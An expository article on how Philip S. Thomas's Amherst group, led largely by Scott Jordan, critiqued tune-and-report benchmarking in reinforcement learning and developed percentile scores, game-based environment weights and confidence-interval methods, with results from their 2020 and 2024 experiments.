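# Philip S. Thomas's group on evaluating and benchmarking reinforcement learning algorithms

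## How reinforcement learning algorithms were compared before 2020

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to make decisions that earn reward. Researchers can rarely prove mathematically which of two learning algorithms is better on a hard problem, so they rely on experiments. Philip S. Thomas, a computer scientist at the University of Massachusetts Amherst who is best known for algorithms with high-confidence safety guarantees, has worked with members of his Autonomous Learning Lab on how to run such experiments so that readers can trust the results. Scott Jordan, whose doctoral dissertation Thomas supervised, led much of this work. Jordan dedicates the dissertation, *Rigorous Experimentation for Reinforcement Learning* (2023), to people who skip the results section and people who wrongly believe it, and he credits Thomas's high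 standards with raising the first doubts about the field's experimental habits.

### Agents, environments and runs

In reinforcement learning an agent acts and an environment responds. Cart-Pole is a standard simulated example: a cart slides along a track with a pole hinged on top, and the agent has to keep the pole from falling over. At each time step the agent observes the state (the position and speed of the cart, the angle and angular speed of the pole), pushes the cart left or right, and in the usual version collects a reward of 1 if the pole is still up. The episode ends when the pole tips too far, the cart runs off the track or time runs out. The agent's rule for choosing actions is its policy, which one can write as π(s, a), the probability of taking action a in state s. The return is the sum of the rewards in an episode,

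G = R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + …

where the discount factor γ, a number from 0 to 1, sets how much later rewards count. The agent's aim is a policy with the highest possible expected return.

A learning algorithm changes the policy based on experience. Sarsa, a classic algorithm, estimates the return that will follow each action in each state, usually takes the action with the highest estimate, and adjusts its estimates slightly after every step. The user chooses the size of these adjustments (the step size) and how often the agent tries a random action instead. Settings like these, chosen before the algorithm runs, are called hyperparameters. If the step size is too large, the estimates can diverge, and if it is too small, learning is very slow. A value that works in one environment may fail in another.

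Reinforcement learning results depend partly on chance. The starting state may vary, the environment may respond randomly to the same action, the agent explores at random, and a neural network begins with random weights. A program draws this randomness from a random number generator, which is initialized with a number called the random seed. With a different seed, the same algorithm produces a different result, even with the same hyperparameters and environment. Early differences can also grow, because the agent learns from data that its own actions generate. For example, one agent may balance a pole early through a few lucky pushes and learn from that, while an identical agent spends many more episodes learning from falls. An algorithm's performance on an environment is therefore a random variable, X, and each run (one complete execution of training) yields one draw from it. Researchers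 usually measure X as the average return over all of training or as the return of the final policy.

### Tune-and-report

The inventor of a new algorithm usually chose the environments and the older algorithms to compare it with. For each pairing of algorithm and environment, the researcher searched for good hyperparameters, by hand or automatically, kept the best setting and discarded the other results. The researcher then ran the algorithm several more times with that setting and new seeds, and reported the mean of those runs with an error bar or plotted a learning curve of return against training time. Jordan, Chandak and colleagues (2020) call this method tune-and-report in *Evaluating the Performance of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*. No rule set how much tuning each algorithm received. Jordan says that three to ten final runs were common, and suspects that the number depended more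 on the computers a group had available than on what the experiment needed.

Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, showed that an algorithm's reported performance can depend heavily on the random seeds and the implementation. They ran TRPO, a popular algorithm for controlling simulated robots, ten times on Half-Cheetah, a two-legged running robot, changing only the seed. They then split the runs into two groups of five and averaged each group. The two learning curves looked as if they came from different algorithms, and a t-test averaged over the whole of training gave p = 0.0016. Three public implementations of TRPO, run on Half-Cheetah with the same network size, reached average returns of 1,939, 834 and 205, so whether a new algorithm beat TRPO could depend on which implementation it was compared with. None of the seven well-known papers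 they tallied averaged more than nine runs, and two averaged only the best few.

Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018), in *How Many Random Seeds?*, treated the number of runs needed to compare algorithms as a standard statistics problem. Their opening example compares two "algorithms" on Half-Cheetah with five seeds each, but both are the same implementation of DDPG, another method for continuous control. Welch's t-test, a standard test for a difference between two means, still gave p = 0.031, and a bootstrap interval for the difference, computed by resampling the data many times, excluded zero, running from 259 to 1,564.

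A single false positive proves little, since a test at the 5% level should produce one in about every twenty comparisons where no real difference exists. In a follow-up, Colas and colleagues gathered better evidence by repeatedly drawing two random groups from 42 runs of a single algorithm and testing for a difference between them. With five runs per group, the bootstrap test wrongly found a difference about 10% of the time, twice its nominal rate, and Welch's test did so slightly more than 5% of the time. Small samples also make tests more likely to miss real differences. In a pilot study, the means of two different variants of DDPG were 1,382 points apart. The chance of missing a difference of that size was 51% with five seeds per variant and 19% with ten.

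Behind these figures is a formula that is worth having. To detect a true difference Δ between two algorithms whose results both have standard deviation σ, with a 5% false-alarm rate and an 80% chance of success, each algorithm needs about

n = 2(1.96 + 0.84)² σ²/Δ² ≈ 15.7 σ²/Δ²

runs, so halving the difference quadruples the bill. *What Broke & Why* (2026), on the reinforcement learning stage in the training of language models, applies the same calculation to current systems: with a standard deviation of 0.05 between seeds, a gain of five percentage points takes 16 runs per configuration and a gain of two points takes about 99. The catch is that σ is itself an estimate. Colas and colleagues give a case in which a pilot study of five runs could plausibly understate σ so badly that the calculation would ask for 7 runs where 17 were necessary. They recommend at least 20 runs in the pilot, and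 then more runs than the formula prescribes.

### What tuning hides

Using more seeds would fix much of this, but Jordan and colleagues raise two objections to tune-and-report that apply regardless of the number of runs.

One problem with comparing tuned algorithms is that the results hide the effort of tuning. An algorithm that works only after a long search for the right settings can rank above one that works straight away, and the published table doesn't show how much tuning each needed. The group's extreme example is an algorithm that treats every parameter of the policy as a hyperparameter. On Cart-Pole, such a policy could be a simple rule with four numbers, one for each quantity the agent observes. The user supplies the numbers, and the algorithm learns nothing. Once the tuning search finds numbers that balance the pole, the reported runs are perfect from the first episode, and the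 algorithm looks optimal. Tuning helps real algorithms in a similar but milder way, by giving them information about the particular problem, such as how much to explore or how large their changes to the policy should be.

The other objection concerns the error bars. Researchers compute them from the T fresh runs, all of which share one setting, and so the bars leave out the randomness of the search that found the setting. The standard decomposition of variance makes this exact. Let H stand for the hyperparameters that a search happens to return. If a group repeated the entire exercise, search included, the mean it reported would vary by

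E[Var(X | H)]/T + Var(E[X | H]).

The usual error bar reflects only the term on the left. The term on the right arises because different searches settle on different settings. It can't be seen from a single search, and increasing T doesn't shrink it. Jordan and colleagues cite studies elsewhere in machine learning in which further tuning eliminated the advantage of newer methods over old baselines, as one would expect if this term is large. The choice of hyperparameters can decide a comparison even when there are many runs. Jordan's dissertation shows a learning curve for Cart-Pole, averaged over 1,000 runs per algorithm, in which Q-learning beats Sarsa because Jordan chose the hyperparameters to make it win.

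This complaint was already some years old at Amherst. In *Adaptive Step-Sizes for Reinforcement Learning*, a thesis written under Andrew Barto in the same laboratory, Dabney (2014) sought algorithms that "just work" on any problem, and named the step size as the largest obstacle. Dabney, who thanks Thomas in the thesis as a research collaborator, built two versions of Sarsa that set their own step size and did at least as well as ordinary Sarsa with the best step size found by search. Under tune-and-report, such versions can look no better than ordinary Sarsa, because the comparison doesn't measure their main benefit, which is that the user no longer has to search for a step size.

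Dabney therefore changed the comparison as well. As Jordan and colleagues describe the procedure, the score is a weighted average over all N settings tried during tuning, and the researcher repeats the whole tuning process T times. This fixes both faults. Bad settings lower the score of a hard-to-tune algorithm, and the spread across the T repetitions includes the randomness of the search. However, the procedure needs T times N runs to produce T samples of performance. For one algorithm on one environment, a search over 100 settings, repeated 30 times, would take 3,000 runs and yield 30 data points. The procedure is also unsuitable where tuning isn't feasible, for instance because there is no simulator and a bad policy would do damage.

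A second idea from the thesis addressed the problem that returns on different environments come in different units. Dabney compared algorithms with random policy search by giving a return x the score F(x), the share of randomly drawn policies that do no better than x. A score of 0.9 means that 90% of random policies do no better, so scores have roughly the same meaning in every environment and account for how hard it is. However, on most interesting problems nearly all random policies perform terribly. Any half-competent algorithm beats almost all of them and scores just below 1, so important differences between algorithms appear only in the last decimal places.

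In the 2018 workshop paper *Using Cumulative Distribution Based Performance Analysis to Benchmark Models*, Jordan, Cohen and Thomas addressed the first of Dabney's concerns with a different method. They proposed comparing the whole distribution of results that an algorithm produces as its hyperparameters vary, not only the best result. For example, two algorithms might both reach a best return of 200, one with 60% of the settings a user might reasonably try and the other with 5%. Tune-and-report would give them the same score. Their cumulative distributions, which show the fraction of results at or below each return, would meet at 200 but be far apart below it. The curves therefore show both how good an algorithm can be and how hard it is to find settings that perform that well.

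### Averages over many environments

All of this concerns a single environment, and algorithms may rank differently in another. In experiments by Henderson and colleagues, DDPG scored higher than TRPO on Half-Cheetah (5,037 to 1,255) but lower on Walker2d, another simulated walking robot (1,582 to 3,072). Researchers who want an overall comparison therefore average results over a suite of environments, nearly always with equal weights.

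When all environments in a test suite have equal weight, whoever assembled the suite has decided how much each kind of environment counts. *Re-evaluating Evaluation* (Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues, 2018) illustrates the problem with agents that compete against each other. Agent A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, all by the same margin, so each has an average of zero. If a copy of C is added, B's win over C and A's loss to C each count twice. B then ranks first with an average of 1.15 and A falls to −1.15, although no agent's skill has changed. Near-duplicate environments in a test suite distort an average in the same way.

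Balduzzi and colleagues then applied the point to Atari 2600 video games, on which researchers had been reporting better-than-human play. Their data covered 54 games and 20 players, including a human baseline and a player that chose its actions at random. Instead of weighting the games equally, they took the weights from a contest between two opponents, one choosing players to maximize the score and the other choosing games to minimize it. Under those weights, the human tied for first place with the best programs. They concluded that the programs had looked superhuman because the suite held many games that suited them and few that tested specifically human skills.

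The exact tie is less significant than it may seem, because the mathematics of such a game forces every player that the first opponent uses to score equally. The human's place in that group, however, did depend on the data. The weights also depend on which players are in the table, as the paper acknowledges, and they reflect an adversarial view that a user may have good reason to reject. Still, *Deviation Ratings* (2025), which pools Atari results from numerous papers and applies a related method, also found that the human does relatively well on games that the learning agents struggle with.

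By 2020, the Amherst group had two reasons to distrust a published ranking. Each score depended on how the algorithm had been tuned, and the average depended on how the environments were weighted. A typical paper tests whether a new algorithm can beat its rivals on particular tasks, and a positive result can hide both problems. Jordan and colleagues instead asked which algorithms do well across many different environments with little or no tuning for each. Answering that question required algorithm definitions that left no settings to the user, and environment weights that no algorithm could exploit.

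## The 2020 procedure for scoring algorithms with confidence intervals

Jordan and colleagues presented their procedure at the 2020 International Conference on Machine Learning. They required it to quantify the uncertainty in its results and to produce a score that reflects how hard an algorithm is to use. They also required that no algorithm benefit from an unbalanced set of environments or a scale that happens to favor it, and that the computation be feasible for a typical research group. The procedure has four steps: define each algorithm so that it needs no tuning, convert its returns to a common scale, weight the environments, and compute confidence intervals for the final score.

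### Algorithms that need no tuning

Jordan and colleagues count an algorithm as complete on an environment if the only input it needs is basic information about that environment, such as the number of actions and state features. By this standard, "Sarsa" alone is incomplete because the user still has to supply a step size. It becomes complete when rules are added for choosing the step size and any other settings. Such a rule can be a fixed number, a random draw or an automatic search, as long as the search happens within the training time that every algorithm gets and carries nothing over between runs.

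None of the algorithms in their study had a complete definition, so they drew the hyperparameters at random for each run. For PPO, a widely used algorithm that limits how much the policy can change in one update, they drew the limit from the range 0.1 to 0.3, with every value equally likely. For ordinary Sarsa on environments with continuous states, such as Cart-Pole, they drew the step size from the range 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻³, with each factor of ten equally likely.

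Random draws repair the error bars of tune-and-report, which leave out the randomness of the search. When every run has its own setting H, the variance of the mean is

(E[Var(X | H)] + Var(E[X | H])) / T,

and both terms shrink as T grows. The draws also make the score reflect ease of use, because runs with bad settings count. The method is cheap as well. T runs give T independent measurements, whereas Dabney's repeated tuning needed N times as many.

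The drawback is that the score now depends on the ranges as well as the algorithm. If an algorithm works only with step sizes between 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻³, a third of its runs succeed with the range above, but only a sixth succeed if someone extends the range down to 10⁻⁹. Jordan and colleagues admit that their own experience with the algorithms and environments influenced their ranges. They argue that anyone can inspect a complete definition and test whether it favours one algorithm, and they warn against fitting the ranges to a particular set of environments. A complete definition makes bias easier to detect but doesn't prevent it. An inventor could still choose a narrow range around good settings for the new algorithm and wide ranges for its rivals.

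Some of the ranges are also wider than an experienced user would choose. For Sarsa, the probability of taking a random action could be anything from 0 to 1, so on about half of the runs the agent acted at random more than half of the time. In *Position* (2024), Jordan, White and colleagues set this probability to 0.02 when they used Sarsa to study exploration. A low score under the 2020 definitions means that an algorithm does badly when the user has only a rough idea of how to set its hyperparameters, which is a harder situation than many users face.

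### Scores as percentiles

The 2020 paper scores each run by its average return over the whole of training, so an algorithm that learns quickly scores higher than one that finds the same policy late. These averages need a common scale before they can be compared across environments. For example, an agent crossing a gridworld to reach a goal loses a point for every step, while an agent in Cart-Pole gains one.

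A common way to normalize scores is the performance ratio, which divides an algorithm's mean score by the mean score of a reference algorithm or a human player. Jordan and colleagues object that the ratio depends on where an environment's scale starts. A gain of 0.5 doubles a score of 0.5 but raises a score of 1,000.5 by only 0.05%. The ratio also treats equal gains as equally difficult, although the last few points are often the hardest to get.

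Averaging the ratios causes a worse problem, because the choice of reference can determine the ranking. For example, suppose A averages 10 on one environment and 20 on another, while B averages 20 and 10. With B as the reference, A's ratios are 0.5 and 2, so A scores 1.25 and B scores 1. With A as the reference, B scores 1.25 and A scores 1. A geometric mean gives a tie in both cases but doesn't fix the other problems. In the 2024 paper, Jordan and colleagues subtract the lowest possible score before dividing, which accounts for where the scale starts but not for some gains being harder than others.

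Rescaling every environment's scores to run from 0 to 1 doesn't make them comparable either. In an example from the 2020 paper, a random policy gets about 0 in an environment with scores from −100 to 10, and about 20 in another with scores from 10 to 1,000. After rescaling, its scores are 0.91 and 0.01.

Performance percentiles instead adapt Dabney's comparison with random policies. Jordan and colleagues replaced the random policies with runs of a real learning algorithm. Let k be the reference algorithm on some environment. Its cumulative distribution function,

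Fₖ(x) = Pr(Xₖ ≤ x),

is the share of k's runs that score x or less. A run of algorithm i that scores x receives the percentile Fₖ(x), and the score of algorithm i against k is the average percentile of its runs, E[Fₖ(Xᵢ)]. If there are no ties, an algorithm scores 0.5 against itself. The full definition allows a weighted mixture of reference algorithms in place of a single one.

On this scale, the importance of a gap between two scores depends on how many of the reference algorithm's runs fall inside it, not on its size in points. Jordan and colleagues interpret this as difficulty, meaning how lucky the reference algorithm would have to be to do as well.

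A small invented example, with four runs of each algorithm, shows how the measure behaves:

| Algorithm | Scores of its runs | Mean | Percentile score against the other |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −20, 8, 9, 10 | 1.75 | 0.75 |
| B | 5, 6, 7, 7.5 | 6.375 | 0.25 |

A's run of −20 beats none of B's runs and gets 0. Its other three runs beat all of B's and get 1, so A's average is 0.75. Each of B's runs beats only the −20 and gets 0.25. A therefore wins clearly, even though its mean is less than a third of B's. The percentiles would be the same if the failed run had scored −20,000.

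This happens because the percentile score is a probability of winning. Pick one run of each algorithm at random. If i's run scored x, the chance that k's run did no better is Fₖ(x). Averaging over all the scores that i might get gives

E[Fₖ(Xᵢ)] = Pr(Xₖ ≤ Xᵢ),

which is the probability that i equals or beats k. When scores are continuous, ties have probability zero, so this is simply the probability that i beats k. In the example, A wins 12 of the 16 possible pairings, or 0.75.

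Whiteson and colleagues proposed this same probability as a measure in 2011. In an appendix to the 2020 paper, Jordan and colleagues object that it ignores the size of differences. If i always scores 1.0 and k always scores 0.99, i gets the maximum score for a tiny advantage. Performance percentiles give the same result, so the objection applies equally to the paper's own measure. In the 2024 paper, Jordan and colleagues state the identity and call it a "convenient property".

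Using several reference algorithms reduces the problem. Measured against a third algorithm, scores of 1.0 and 0.99 get almost the same percentile unless many of that algorithm's runs fall between them. Ignoring the size of differences can even be an advantage, because the size of a failure is often arbitrary. In the 2020 gridworlds, an episode on an N-by-N grid lasts at most 20N² steps, so the worst return on a 10-by-10 grid is −2,000. Doubling the step limit would double the penalty for an agent that never reaches the goal. An algorithm's mean could then fall sharply, but its percentile score would barely change. The measure is much less suitable where a bad run does real damage, because it doesn't distinguish a poor result from a disaster. Jordan and colleagues also recommend plotting the full distribution of results on each environment, which would reveal a run like A's −20.

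### Weights from a game

Combining the percentiles into one score requires weights for the environments and for the reference algorithms. Jordan and colleagues took these from a version of the two-player game that Balduzzi and colleagues had applied to Atari. One player again picks an algorithm i to make its score as high as possible. The opponent, who tries to make the score as low as possible, now picks a reference algorithm k as well as an environment j. The 2020 study had 11 algorithms and 15 environments, so the first player had 11 options and the opponent had 165. The aggregate score of algorithm i is

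yᵢ = Σⱼ Σₖ qⱼₖ E[Fₖⱼ(Xᵢⱼ)],

where qⱼₖ is the weight that the opponent's strategy gives to environment j with reference algorithm k. The opponent has little reason to choose an environment on which the strongest algorithms do well, so nobody should be able to lift an algorithm up the ranking by adding near-copies of its best environment.

They found the weights with a modified version of the method in *α-Rank* (2019), which ranks strategies using a model of evolution. It works like a random walk over every possible situation in the game, such as "Sarsa on Cart-Pole, with PPO as the reference". At each step, one player considers switching to another option. The walk may move if the switch would benefit that player, is much less likely to move if it would make no difference, and never moves if it would hurt. A situation's weight is the share of time the walk spends there in the long run. In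 rock-paper-scissors, for example, the walk cycles through the options and each gets a third. The weight qⱼₖ is the total share of time spent on environment j with reference k, summed over the first player's algorithms.

In the original method, a parameter, α, controls how strictly the walk avoids worse options. The usual advice is to set it as high as numerical precision allows, but the right value then depends on the data. Jordan and colleagues were concerned that this dependence would bias the result, so they fixed the rule as described above. A walk that never moves to a worse option can get stuck, so they added occasional jumps to a random situation, a technique from PageRank, Google's method for ranking web pages. With 11 × 165 = 1,815 situations, a jump happens once every 1,815 steps on average.

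They chose α-Rank because it makes both the weights and their confidence intervals efficient to compute. However, the modified rule depends only on whether a switch helps a player, and not on how much. Its weights can therefore differ from those of a true equilibrium, in which the opponent holds the first player to the lowest score possible. Take another invented case, with two algorithms, two environments and a fixed reference algorithm:

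| Algorithm | Percentile score on environment 1 | Percentile score on environment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| B | 0.4 | 0.6 |

When the first player has chosen A and the opponent has chosen environment 1, the opponent gains by moving to environment 2. The first player then switches to B, the opponent returns to environment 1, and the first player goes back to A. The walk spends equal time in all four combinations, so each environment gets a weight of 1/2, and A scores 0.55 to B's 0.50. Under the equilibrium weights of 3/7 and 4/7, A and B tie at about 0.51. A's lead therefore depends on the choice of weights, which the game was supposed to prevent. The 2024 paper instead defines its adversarial weights by the equilibrium.

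In *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory*, Lanctot, Larson and colleagues (2023) criticise adversarial weighting more generally. They mainly target the method of Balduzzi and colleagues, and describe the 2020 procedure as a similar game that also needs scores on a common scale. They object that the opponent may concentrate on a few tasks, so that most of the data hardly counts, and that users can't give more weight to the tasks they care about. The random jumps in the 2020 procedure give every environment some weight, but the jumps alone guarantee each one a weight of only about 0.00004.

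Lanctot and colleagues instead treat each task as a voter that ranks the agents, and combine the rankings with a voting rule. This method needs no common scale and lets the user decide how much each task counts. But a ranking records only which agent did better on a task, so it holds less information than a probability of winning. Fixing the weights in advance seems better for a researcher who already knows which environments matter, and the last step of the 2020 procedure also works with fixed weights.

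### From runs to confidence intervals

Every quantity in the formula for yᵢ is an estimate. The percentiles depend on the estimated distributions of two algorithms, and the weights depend on the percentiles. An ordinary confidence interval for a weighted average treats the weights as known, so it would leave out part of the uncertainty. Performance bound propagation (PBP) starts with the uncertainty in the raw runs and carries it through each calculation.

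PBP begins by putting bounds on the distribution of each algorithm's scores on each environment. The T observed runs give an estimate of the curve F, and a standard result, the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, gives a band around the estimate that contains the whole true curve with probability at least 1 − d. The half-width of the band is

√(ln(2/d) / (2T)).

For 95% confidence overall, Jordan and colleagues divide the permitted 5% chance of error equally among the 165 pairs of algorithm and environment, so d = 0.05/165, or about 0.0003. The half-widths are then:

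| Runs per algorithm and environment | Half-width of the band |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.66 |
| 100 | 0.21 |
| 1,000 | 0.07 |
| 10,000 | 0.02 |

The curve only rises from 0 to 1, so a band that extends 0.66 in each direction rules out very little. With four runs, as in the example of A and B, the half-width would be 1.05 and the band would rule out nothing. The main cause is the square root in the formula, because of which a band ten times narrower takes a hundred times as many runs. Covering 165 curves at once matters less, since even for a single curve the half-width at 100 runs would be 0.14.

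PBP then uses these bands to bound each mean percentile. To find the lowest value of i's score against k, it assumes i's runs are as bad as i's band allows and k's runs are as good as k's band allows. To find the highest, it assumes the reverse. Each band can move the result by up to about its half-width, so with 100 runs the true score could be as much as 0.42 above or below the estimate. This step adds no chance of error, because all 1,815 intervals are correct whenever all 165 bands are.

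The last calculation finds the lowest and highest aggregate scores that are compatible with those intervals. With fixed weights, these are the weighted sums of the lower and upper bounds. With weights from the game, when the intervals for two payoffs overlap, it is unclear whether a switch would help a player, and so whether the random walk would move. PBP therefore allows any probability for that move, from zero up to its normal value, and searches for the combinations that give each algorithm its lowest and highest scores. An earlier approach, from *Multiagent Evaluation under Incomplete Information* (2019), could bound the weights, but Jordan and colleagues get tighter intervals by bounding the score directly.

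They prove that the resulting limits, Yᵢ⁻ and Yᵢ⁺, satisfy

Pr(Yᵢ⁻ ≤ yᵢ ≤ Yᵢ⁺ for every algorithm i) ≥ 1 − δ.

With δ = 0.05, if many groups repeated the whole experiment, on average at least 95% of them would obtain a set of intervals with no errors. A reader can therefore compare any two of the 11 algorithms without further correcting for the number of comparisons. The guarantee holds for any number of runs and any distribution of scores, provided the runs are independent and the scores have known limits. It covers only the 15 chosen environments and the algorithms as defined, so it doesn't extend to another environment or a different range of step sizes.

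This guarantee makes the intervals wide. PBP finds the worst and best cases separately for each algorithm, so A's lower limit may be based on weights that hurt A while B's upper limit is based on different weights that help B, even though both algorithms are scored with the same weights. Their intervals can therefore overlap even when A would beat B under every set of weights that fits the data. In the 2024 paper, Jordan and colleagues acknowledge that this search over weights makes the intervals very loose.

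The 2020 paper also considers two alternatives that give narrower intervals. PBP-t replaces the bounds on the mean percentiles with intervals based on Student's t-distribution and treats the estimated distribution of the reference algorithm as exact. The percentile bootstrap resamples the runs 10,000 times, recalculates all the aggregate scores each time and takes the interval from their spread. This can take over four hours when there are 10,000 runs per pair. Jordan and colleagues had no proof that either method would keep its error rate below 5% on their data, so they tested both experimentally.

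## What the experiments of 2020 and 2024 found, and how many runs they needed

Jordan and colleagues first applied the procedure to 11 algorithms on 15 small environments, with 10,000 runs of each algorithm on each environment, or 1.65 million in all. Eight of the environments were gridworlds and chains, in which the agent walks along a row of states to the far end. The others were Cart-Pole, Mountain Car (rocking an underpowered car out of a valley), Acrobot (swinging up a two-jointed arm) and four versions of pinball, in which the agent steers a ball around obstacles into a hole. Most runs lasted 100 episodes.

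### The 2020 ranking

The comparison included three versions each of Sarsa, Q-learning and actor-critic. Q-learning is closely related to Sarsa, and actor-critic learns a policy and an estimate of its returns at the same time. The basic version of each algorithm drew its step size at random, the "scaled" version divided the step size by the number of features, and the third used Parl2, a rule from Dabney's thesis that adjusts the step size during learning. The other two algorithms were PPO and NAC-TD, a variant of actor-critic with three step sizes.

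| Algorithm | Score | 95% interval from PBP |
|---|---|---|
| Sarsa-Parl2 | 0.462 | 0.390 to 0.554 |
| Q-Parl2 | 0.437 | 0.378 to 0.563 |
| AC-Parl2 | 0.158 | 0.077 to 0.313 |
| Sarsa, scaled | 0.093 | 0.034 to 0.228 |
| Actor-critic, scaled | 0.085 | 0.031 to 0.215 |
| Sarsa | 0.083 | 0.029 to 0.202 |
| Actor-critic | 0.079 | 0.028 to 0.203 |
| Q-learning, scaled | 0.069 | 0.024 to 0.197 |
| Q-learning | 0.064 | 0.021 to 0.178 |
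| NAC-TD | 0.052 | 0.018 to 0.164 |
| PPO | 0.051 | 0.017 to 0.175 |

Sarsa-Parl2 and Q-Parl2 are clearly ahead of the other nine algorithms, but the data don't show which of the two is better. The intervals of those nine all overlap, so each could rank anywhere from third to eleventh.

According to Jordan and colleagues, every algorithm performed close to optimally in its best runs. The algorithms differed in how often their runs went well and how often they diverged. The Parl2 versions rarely diverged, an advantage that tune-and-report would have hidden. Jordan and colleagues also noticed that Sarsa scored above Q-learning, and that NAC-TD scored below actor-critic, partly because nobody knows how to set its three step sizes. Both patterns are plausible, but the overall scores don't establish either.

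PPO's last place is weak evidence against it. Its score was only 0.0008 below NAC-TD's. By mean return, PPO came last in two of the 15 environments and fourth on all four gridworlds, while NAC-TD came last in ten environments. The setup also suited PPO badly. People usually run PPO with neural networks and long training, but here it had a linear policy on the continuous environments, with a step size anywhere from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻³. PPO also waited 64 to 256 steps between rounds of learning, whereas Sarsa learns after every step. The shorter chains take nine steps to cross, so even an agent that already crossed one perfectly would finish between 7 and 28 of its 100 episodes before each update. Such delays lower an average taken over all of training. The result suggests that PPO is hard to use on small problems when the user has only a rough idea of good settings, but it is little evidence of how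 a tuned PPO with a neural network would perform.

### How much the scoring method matters

Q-Parl2's second place is more puzzling. It ranked first or second by mean return in ten environments, including all the gridworlds and chains, but it had the lowest mean return of all eleven algorithms on three of the four pinball environments. On Pinball Box it averaged 4,247, against 8,823 for Sarsa-Parl2. Q-learning can diverge with linear function approximation, which may have happened on pinball, although Q-Parl2 used the same kind of approximation on Cart-Pole and Acrobot and came second on both.

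The adversarial weights should have penalized such a weakness. They didn't, probably because Sarsa-Parl2 had the highest mean return on every pinball environment, so the opponent had little to gain there. It could lower scores more by using Q-Parl2 as the reference on the gridworlds and chains, where the two algorithms are about equally good. Weights concentrated there would give both algorithms a score near 0.5 and the rest a score near zero, which is roughly what the table shows.

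The 2024 study by Jordan and colleagues provides another check, because it ranked eight of the algorithms by performance ratios as well as by percentiles. Both rankings used adversarial weights. The paper gives the ranks of five algorithms:

| Algorithm | Rank by percentiles | Rank by ratios |
|---|---|---|
| Sarsa-Parl2 | 1 | 2 |
| Q-Parl2 | 2 | 8 |
| AC-Parl2 | 3 | 3 |
| Actor-critic, scaled | 5 | 1 |
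| NAC-TD | 7 | 4 |

When the scale for normalizing scores changed, Q-Parl2 fell from second to last and scaled actor-critic rose from fifth to first, while Sarsa-Parl2 did well on both scales. Chance can hardly explain these shifts, since the study had about 334,000 runs per pair, and for Q-Parl2 the choice of scale mattered more than any number of extra runs could. Ratios, unlike percentiles, reflect how much an algorithm wins or loses by. The change of scale also altered the weights, because the opponent in the game responds to the normalized scores, and the ranks alone don't show how much each effect contributed.

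### Testing the confidence intervals

In 2020, Jordan and colleagues tested how often PBP and its two alternatives produced intervals that missed the true scores, and whether the intervals were narrow enough to tell algorithms apart. They simulated 1,000 complete studies at each of five sample sizes, using four algorithms (the three Parl2 versions and scaled Sarsa) on nine environments. This took 11.14 million runs for each pair of algorithm and environment, or about 400 million in total.

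In the table below, the first figure in each cell is the share of studies in which at least one interval missed the true value. This share should be at most 5%. The second figure is the share of algorithm pairs that the intervals separated.

| Runs per pair | PBP | PBP-t | Percentile bootstrap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0% / 0% | 100% / 0% | 11.2% / 11% |
| 30 | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% | 9.2% / 37% |
| 100 | 0% / 0% | 0% / 2% | 8.4% / 74% |
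| 1,000 | 0% / 0% | 0% / 34% | 5.7% / 83% |
| 10,000 | 0% / 33% | 0.3% / 83% | 6.9% / 83% |

At most five of the six pairs (83%) could be separated. A bug had made the Parl2 step sizes ten times too small, so Sarsa-Parl2 and Q-Parl2 had almost identical scores.

PBP never failed, but it separated no pairs until 10,000 runs, and then only a third of them. The bootstrap separated most pairs with 100 runs but failed too often. With 1,000 simulated studies, a method whose true failure rate was 5% would usually show a rate within about 1.4 points of 5%. So the bootstrap's 5.7% at 1,000 runs is acceptable, but its 6.9% at 10,000 probably isn't due to chance. PBP-t looks like a good compromise at large sample sizes. But it failed every time at 10 runs and never at 30, which is strange, and Jordan and colleagues don't explain it.

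They recommended 1,000 to 10,000 runs per pair and preferred PBP-t to the bootstrap. They wrote that 10,000 runs were "not burdensome" in a fast language such as Julia or C++, where their programs ran about a hundred times faster than similar ones in Python. They added that researchers already make many runs during tuning and never report them. To reduce the number of runs, they suggested comparing fewer algorithms on fewer environments, or stopping early on pairs whose results are already clear, provided the statistics account for the repeated checking.

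### Making do with a few runs

Researchers running large deep learning experiments can't follow that advice. Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021) report in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* that five runs on each of more than 50 Atari games take over 1,000 days of GPU time. That is about four days per run, so 1,000 runs of a single algorithm on each of 50 games would take more than 500 years on one GPU. Agarwal and colleagues asked how to learn as much as possible from 3 to 10 runs.

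Their main case study was Atari 100k, a set of 26 games on which an agent may practice for only two or three hours of play. They ran five published algorithms 100 times each and found that the usual summary, the median score across games, needed 50 to 100 runs to be reliable. When they used medians to compare an algorithm with an artificially improved copy, they needed about 25 runs to detect a 25% improvement and 100 runs to detect a 10% improvement.

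They proposed replacing the median with the interquartile mean, which drops the lowest and highest quarters of all the runs and averages the rest. They computed confidence intervals by resampling the runs within each game, so ten runs on each of 26 games give 260 scores to work with. These intervals worked well with about ten or more runs per game but were too narrow with three.

The interquartile mean needs fewer runs partly because it ignores extreme results, and these may be what the user cares about. Suppose two algorithms have eight runs each:

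| Algorithm | Scores of its runs | Interquartile mean | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0, 0, 8, 8, 8, 8, 9, 9 | 8 | 6.25 |
| B | 8, 8, 8, 8, 8, 8, 9, 9 | 8 | 8.25 |

Algorithm A fails in a quarter of its runs, yet the interquartile mean rates the two algorithms equally. Jordan and colleagues therefore kept the ordinary mean in 2024, arguing that anyone who wants a reliable algorithm needs a measure that includes the worst runs. This is consistent with their 2020 results, in which failed runs accounted for much of the difference between algorithms. The interquartile mean could still be a reasonable choice for a researcher who wants to know what an algorithm typically achieves.

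### The 2024 experiment

In 2024, Jordan and colleagues asked how many runs a reliable comparison needs. They took eight algorithms and 14 environments from the earlier study and ran each algorithm about 334,000 times on each environment, for 37 million runs altogether. They treated these results as the truth and sampled from them at random to simulate smaller studies. They simulated 1,000 studies at each of six sizes, from 10 to 1,000 runs per pair of algorithm and environment, and computed bootstrap intervals for each study. This time a run's score was the expected return of its final policy, and the main experiments used performance ratios.

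At 100 runs per pair, the average interval was 0.150 wide with uniform weighting and 0.183 with adversarial weighting, on a scale where most scores lie between 0 and 1. Interval width usually shrinks with the square root of the number of runs, so reaching a width of 0.05 under uniform weighting would take about 900 runs per pair.

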